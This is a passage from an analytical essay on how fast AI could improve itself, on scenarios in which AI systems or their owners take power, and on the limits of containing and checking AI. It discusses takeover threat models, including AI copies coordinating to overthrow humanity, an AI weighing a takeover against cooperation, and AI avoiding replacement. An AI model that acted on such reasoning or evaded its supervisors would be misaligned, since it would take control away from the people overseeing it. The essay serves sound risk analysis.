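Speed and numbers remain advantages under both forms of the hardness assumption, because most of the work in these examples is tractable. Even if the strong form held for every difficult design or prediction, 100,000 copies could still translate software, search databases, write to potential helpers and try known methods of breaking into computers. Holden Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI systems could defeat humanity by force of numbers relies on this kind of work.

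These advantages depend on how much of the work has to wait for experiments or people, how much of it copies can divide among themselves, and how much effort it takes to coordinate them. They also depend on hardware, which is a much tighter limit for an AI working in secret. The Bun rewrite cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, or about $234 a day for each of the 64 copies. At that rate, 100,000 copies would cost more than $23 million a day. Cheaper models would cost less, but an AI that had escaped from its developer would still have to earn or steal the money, or break into many computers. An AI that its developer already runs in large numbers would have the hardware from the start.

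## How fast AI could improve itself

AI research is one of the jobs that many fast copies of an AI could do. If they built better AI systems, which then built even better ones, progress might speed up with little help from people. Naam uses a short calculation to argue that the difficulty of designing minds would prevent this.

### Naam's square law

Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N^2 units of work, and that the number of units a mind can do equals its intelligence. If the whole team that built an AI has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI can do 2 units of work. The best mind it can design then has an intelligence of √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 percent of its own. In a passage Gwern quotes, Naam rounds this to 70 percent and concludes that it is "not escape velocity".

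The calculation is inconsistent, because by its own rule a team with an intelligence of 1 could only design a mind of intelligence 1, not the mind of intelligence 2 it starts with. Naam's follow-up post uses a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that avoids this problem by assuming a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. The first mind can then do 4 units of work and the second 8, which is enough to design an intelligence of √8, or 2.83. The next mind reaches 3.36, and the series levels off at 4. On these assumptions, AI improves itself by less each time. Naam says a runaway is ruled out in almost every case where difficulty rises more than proportionally with intelligence.

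Gwern points out that an AI need never build anything less intelligent than itself, because it can copy itself. The larger problem is that Naam holds computing resources fixed. If every mind in the series had twice as much hardware, the plateau would be at 8 instead of 4, and if each had more hardware than the last, there might be no plateau. Gwern also denies that a dangerous takeoff needs "escape velocity", since the operators of a runaway train lose control of it even though it doesn't accelerate forever.

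### When each improvement costs more than the last

Even exponential difficulty, which Naam thinks possible, would not settle the matter, because the effort available for research can grow exponentially too.

Suppose we measure progress in steps, each of which doubles the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips do twice as much work. A is the number of steps taken so far. Each step multiplies the cost of the next one by 2^a, because researchers find the easier ideas first. It also multiplies research effort by 2^b, because the same chips can now run more AI researchers. If twice as many researchers made twice as much progress, b would be 1, but it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The speed of progress is effort divided by cost:

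2^(bA) / 2^(aA) = 2^((b − a)A)

Progress slows if b is smaller than a, stays steady if they are equal, and accelerates if b is larger. The table assumes the first step takes a year.

| Cost multiplies by | Effort multiplies by | Tenth step takes | All ten steps take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a = 1) | 1.41 (b = 0.5) | 23 years | 75 years |
| 2 (a = 1) | 2 (b = 1) | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.41 (a = 0.5) | 2 (b = 1) | 16 days | 3.3 years |

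The effort required rises exponentially in all three rows. A critic therefore has to show that it rises faster than the effort available, and no hardness theorem proves this. For example, finding the best possible settings for a neural network is NP-hard, but developers train useful networks without finding the best settings.

Whether difficulty counts as exponential also depends on how we measure ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved in almost a straight line on the Elo scale, which the Princeton post cites as a sign of diminishing returns. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8. Measured by those odds, the programs improved exponentially. Software efficiency is easier to interpret because it has a natural unit,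 the computation needed for a given task. However, Ord notes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

### Why growth would not become infinite

In the last row of the table, each step takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. If this continued, AI would complete infinitely many steps within 3.4 years. On a graph, the curve would approach a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, at that date. Economists' models of self-improvement often have such an asymptote. In the simplest ones, capability x grows at a rate proportional to x^r, and any r above 1 produces an asymptote.

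Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If x grows at a rate proportional to x · log x, it eventually overtakes every exponential but is still finite at every date. This equation is a rather special case, but such growth becomes normal once a model allows for the time it takes to build each new AI. Suppose every improvement cycle takes three months and squares the AI's capability, starting from 2. Capability reaches 65,536 after one year and a 78-digit number after two, but it never becomes infinite because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period.

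An asymptote therefore requires the time per cycle, which Ord calls the generation time, to approach zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the first cycle takes two years and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, the总 total time grows without limit even though the cycles keep getting shorter. If the cycles shorten quickly enough, each improvement can be small, as long as the improvements add up to unlimited growth.

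Real cycles cannot shrink this way. In the table's last row, the fiftieth step would take little more than a second. An AI might be able to rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds, but improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and Ord thinks a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI could shorten many of these times, but he thinks they are very unlikely to approach zero. The time each test took also limited even a perfect agent in Luuk's simulation.

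Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through these phases:

0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. Cycles can't get any shorter, and growth settles at a much faster exponential rate.
3. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a halt.

Suppose each cycle improves AI by 20 percent. With a cycle of six months, AI improves by a factor of 1.44 a year. If AI cuts the cycle to one month and can't reduce it further, the factor rises to about 8.9. This would be a very large change, even though growth would be exponential both before and after it.

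In the last phase, improvement could level off below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Neural networks might reach their limit while some other kind of AI could go further. Silicon chips also have limits, and training data may lack information that some skills require. Improvement could stop because the AI that started the process had a weakness that its successors inherited. An explosion might therefore end well above human ability but far below the omniscient planner that some arguments assume.

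### Estimates of the feedback

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate. Its main evidence is that in several areas of software, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. In the terms used above, this suggests that b is larger than a.

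A technology can help improve itself without causing runaway improvement. The first successful plain-paper photocopier, introduced in 1959, presumably helped its makers design better photocopiers by saving them trips to the library, but the effect was tiny and soon died out. AI differs because it could eventually do most of the AI research itself.

Forethought also estimates, very roughly, that language models need about 100,000 times more computation to learn than a person does. Closing this gap would require about 17 doublings in efficiency. These would take 3.4 years at the rate in the table's last row and almost 900 years at the rate in the first, so fairly small changes in a and b greatly change the time needed.

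More recent data suggest that the feedback is still too weak for AI progress to accelerate on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate without extra chips or people if each point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, without extra chips or people, each new point would take about 5.5 percent longer than the last, and progress would be half as fast after 13 points. But they say the gain has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

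METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

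Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The result is also compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because a company that keeps adding chips and staff can speed up even if the feedback could not sustain itself.

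*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same one-off benefit a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. One of its four measures, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

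Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before they used AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued from this figure and standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Even so, the company's progress may not double if its researchers still have to wait for experiments, because faster coding does not shorten that wait (Amdahl's law).

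Judgment may also limit how fast AI could improve itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of skills useful in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving at tasks with automatic checks, but that when models designed new evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. An AI that writes code very well but chooses poor research questions would still need people to direct it.

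Better data may matter as much as better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If large models follow the same pattern, AI researchers will have to find or create better data as well as better algorithms. AI can help, but it may need people or experiments to supply information that no existing text contains.

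### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record looked like evidence of a much larger acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The test text came from OpenAI's own code.

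Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the probability a model typically gives the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent of its value each year and now rises by about 17 percent.

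This does not mean that AI capabilities improved seven times faster. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) emphasises that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by practising problems. For example, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability show no break in trend corresponding to the one in the loss. METR's tentative explanation is that some models make better use of long answers than others.

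The data also don't show that AI caused the improvement. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The earlier figures fit this account, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged from late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, which is roughly twice the earlier rate rather than seven times that rate. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test set was small and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

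The fall in loss is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence of self-improvement. If the new rate continued for several more years, it would be harder to explain as a backlog. Ord warns that even then, no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will keep accelerating, because the returns to research can change later.

### Three kinds of takeoff

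Unlimited growth is the easiest kind of takeoff to reject, though an argument for AI risk can be made without assuming it. Matter and energy are finite, and improvement cycles cannot become infinitely short, so growth would be limited whether or not either form of the hardness assumption is true.

A rapid rise to a level far above human ability is more plausible. Research effort would have to grow faster than the effort needed for each new improvement over many steps, and the ceiling on ability would have to be high. The basic form of the assumption allows both. If the strong form held for AI design, this kind of takeoff would be unlikely, because better designs would soon become intractable to find. The evidence so far counts against the strong form holding for AI design. Patel and Han's figures imply that small models became about 44 times more efficient to train in six years, and human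 brains show that much more efficient learning is physically possible. Neither shows that researchers can keep finding improvements with manageable effort.

The strong form could also be false for AI design but true for some other things a superintelligence might want to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow improvement at AI research from broader improvement at other work. An AI could become very good at making AI software more efficient and still be unable to predict how a new molecular machine would behave.

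A large acceleration that ends soon is compatible with both forms. In the first row of the table, progress steadily slows, but if automation made research effort 100 times greater at the start, the company would get 13 doublings in efficiency in about 26 months instead of 216 years. Even if each step required four times as much research effort as the last, the company would get four doublings in about four months instead of 34 years. Coordination and waiting for experiments would make a hundredfold increase in useful effort harder to achieve, but a smaller increase could still matter a great deal.

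Ord thinks AI research could become dangerously fast even if it only sped up by a constant factor. If it went ten times as fast, society would face a decade of AI progress every year, and safety research might not speed up as much. A company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

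## Takeover arguments that need no exceptional problem-solving

A takeover might not require AI that improves itself or outperforms a capable person at even one task. Human-level AIs could win by outnumbering people, institutions could stop needing people, or a few people could use obedient AI to seize power. None of these scenarios involves solving problems that human experts cannot solve, so all of them would remain possible even if the strong form of the hardness assumption held everywhere.

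### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with human-like abilities in research and planning could overthrow humanity if they worked together to do it. He assumes that the systems can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and his argument requires no greater ability. He leaves aside whether AI would want to overthrow humanity.

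The chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

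Karnofsky's count of copies is high because he assumes a training run of 10^30 operations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so those chips would need about 18 years at full speed to finish that run. Developers have trained today's models with far less computation, on chips that can run far fewer copies.

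Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a more direct estimate. OpenAI's models handled roughly 19 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025, and the number of workers this represents depends on what counts as one worker.

| What counts as one worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| As many tokens as a person thinks in a working day | 80 million |
| As many tokens as GPT-5 needs to do a programmer's day of work | 2.4 million to 24 million |
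| As much computation as a human brain performs | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the first two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The figures cover only tasks that AI could already do.

At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together used computing power equal to about 6.1 million H100s. If all of it ran digital workers, the central estimate implies about 90 million of them, just under 2 percent of the world's working-age population. Developers also need chips for research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's in 2025. But OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably lies outside these five developers. Karnofsky's several hundred million is therefore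 still high, but no longer implausible. The bigger gap is in ability, since an AI that can't keep a café supplied with bread can't yet fully substitute for a human worker.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, argues that probably no one could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year. A thousand robots in a mine are fairly easy to manage, but a thousand office workers are harder, because they have to do their tasks in the right order without getting in one another's way. Many of their ideas would also need physical prototypes, trials and regulators' approval. The response still calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, on the view that a takeover wouldn't need so many workers.

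A more damaging objection is that the AI systems might not all be on the same side. In 2022 Karnofsky dismissed the idea that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect people, because how the AI systems were divided would not matter if they were willing to coordinate. By July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating AI systems across companies. OpenAI had the largest share of the five developers' computing power, about 28 percent. If every copy of one developer's models rebelled and the other developers' models stayed loyal, the rebels would have much less computing power than their opponents, who could use their own AI to detect and stop them.

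But companies train their models in similar ways, so several models could have the same fault. Karnofsky thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems tried to take over, even if their reasons differed. The argument from numbers therefore depends much more on how many systems share harmful aims than on how clever any of them is.

### Losing influence without a conflict

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that did the same work more cheaply would remove that need. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to rivals that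 didn't.

The argument requires AI that can replace people in most jobs at a competitive price. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than the people it replaces, have hidden aims or coordinate with other AIs. States funded by oil revenue give some idea of what might happen, because a government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them. A government with automated police and soldiers would also have less reason to fear that its forces might refuse an order.

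People could lose influence while getting richer. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US economic output for more than a century. Suppose output grew tenfold while that share fell to 10 percent. Where workers once earned $60 out of every $100, they would now earn $100 out of $1,000. They could buy more of most things, but they would be bidding for land and energy against whoever controlled the other $900. If the prices of such necessities rose fast enough, workers could end up poorer. Some of the $900 would go to human shareholders, but Kulveit and colleagues think markets might move too fast for people to make the decisions themselves.

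Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. The state would then have more power over people, because they would depend on it for their income and it would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance that would slow them down. He points out that people act on what they expect, which is how a false rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. If they expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it long before it could do so.

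This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but it applies mainly to the early stages. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, and AI could make it easier for a state to predict and suppress protests. Resistance would have to succeed before people lost most of their bargaining power. Jedlička doesn't expect a calm outcome either, since he thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

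### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

A head of government or a company could also use AI to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Weaker systems might be enough, because they could replace the many people a coup has always needed to carry out orders, some of whom refuse or warn others.

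A plot that needed 1,000 officials and soldiers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it, would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI could replace all but ten of these people, that chance would rise to about 90 percent. The AI would need only to do their jobs adequately and obey. Training AI to follow its owner's instructions faithfully would help to prevent a rebellion by AI, but it could make this danger worse.

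A few companies already control most of the necessary hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. However, the five are rivals, and anyone attempting a takeover from inside one of them would face other companies and governments with capable AI of their own. This opposition is the best reason to doubt that misuse would lead to a takeover, though it is a weaker reason if one government can order several of the companies to cooperate.

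*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip suppliers across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. Wide access makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it also gives more people the means to do serious damage.

### Harmful goals and limited ability

Unlike the arguments about misuse and gradual disempowerment, Karnofsky's argument works only if AI systems have goals that conflict with ours. Whether they will have such goals doesn't depend on a limit to their ability. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that intelligence is independent of good and evil. An AI that can't design a molecular machine could still have the goal of getting money or avoiding replacement. Researchers have to study how developers train it and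 what they reward to find out whether it will, and no hardness theorem covers that. Heylighen does connect limits with goals, but only by also claiming that workable shortcuts bring human values with them.

A ceiling on ability reduces the harm that bad goals can do and can also make an AI less likely to act on them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments for AI risk assume a system that could take over very easily in many ways. A weaker system has to weigh the chance of failure. If it values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 40 and a failed attempt at 0, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. A limit that cut this chance from 90 to 20 percent would remove its reason to try. But the limit wouldn't deter a system that saw almost no value in cooperating or badly overestimated its chances.

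### The proof that containment is undecidable

Computational limits also apply to whoever supervises AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The proof is the same as the one that rules out a perfect flaw detector, except that the program harms people instead of deleting the user's files.

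Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a superintelligence whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude from these assumptions that no program can guarantee containment.

But developers only need assurance about the systems they choose to build, not about every possible program. Undecidability never applies to a single program with a single input, because a procedure that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" will be correct in that case. Finding out which one is correct may be very hard, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Developers can also refuse to run anything they can't assess. This would fail the paper's definition of containment, because it would stop some harmless systems too,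 but it could still keep people safe.

A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A busy beaver is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved, but an online collaboration settled all of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Fox also disputes that Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues cite, can settle in general whether we can decide if a machine is moral or contained. He thinks proofs may well be possible for certain systems and requirements, such as letting people switch the system off.

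The reply is less reassuring about an AI agent that writes and runs new programs, because its developers didn't choose those programs. The developers could let it run only programs that come with a safety proof, but Alfonseca and colleagues think formal verification is too restrictive for AI that has to deal with problems like epidemics and poverty. They also acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs without such proofs, mostly without harm.

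Proving an AI safe is hard in practice because nobody can yet define "harm" precisely enough for a proof, or reliably predict what a model with billions of learned numbers will do in a new situation. Both difficulties would remain even if the undecidability theorem were false.

### When checking is easier than finding

A supervisor who can't prove that an AI is safe can still check its work. When an answer comes with short evidence, such as a formal proof or an input that triggers a software flaw, checking it is much easier than producing it. People who have checked such an answer can safely accept it from an AI they don't trust.

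Many answers have no such evidence. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, but nobody knows of any type of short evidence that would show, for every list of stops, that a route is the shortest. Business and political decisions are even harder to check. A minister can confirm that a proposed reform fits the budget, but not that it will leave people better off in ten years or that the AI didn't overlook a better option.

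Complexity theory helps somewhat with checking precise claims. In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof that a fast checker can ask a far more powerful machine a series of random questions and use the answers to verify many claims that have no known short proof. The checker doesn't need to trust the machine, because a false claim will almost certainly lead to an inconsistent answer. But the method works only on mathematical statements, so it can't check a claim like "this reform will benefit the country."

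Another obstacle is that AI may work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. If 7 million digital workers each made one important decision an hour, and a person needed ten minutes to check each decision, checking them all would take about 1.2 million people. Checking a random 1 percent would take about 12,000. These checkers would soon notice a common fault, but about 99 percent of the bad decisions would still go unchecked.

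### Institutions with AI of their own

Supervisors can use AI too, and so can armies, courts and health services. Barak and Edelman expected people with AI assistants to be a match for an AI that tried to seize control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

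His main example is protection against disease. He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of an airborne infection by a factor of 4, immediate detection by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing. He also wants people to have personal AI that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. It could still be useful if it were somewhat weaker than the AI trying to persuade them.

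Buterin says his defences would work only if the leading AI does not control everyone's physical security, cannot disable all the defences by hacking, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody tries to protect themselves. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets far ahead of all the others.

A LessWrong post, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, replies that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. In the scenario, all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, which could supply poor defences or none. Buterin's case therefore requires several independent AI systems nearly as capable as the leader, including some that people have good reason to trust. That brings back the difficulty of supervising AI whose work people can't easily check.

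Human institutions also speed up less than technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the results of its final trial. This may be because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. AI could prepare the papers in an hour, but only people could change the rule. Faster decisions aren't always better. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban Missile Crisis, believed that the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

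AI's speed and numbers could help institutions most in defensive work that doesn't have to wait for a human decision, such as screening for new diseases. For slower decisions, institutions could agree in advance on what to do in an emergency, so that people would have less to decide when one came.
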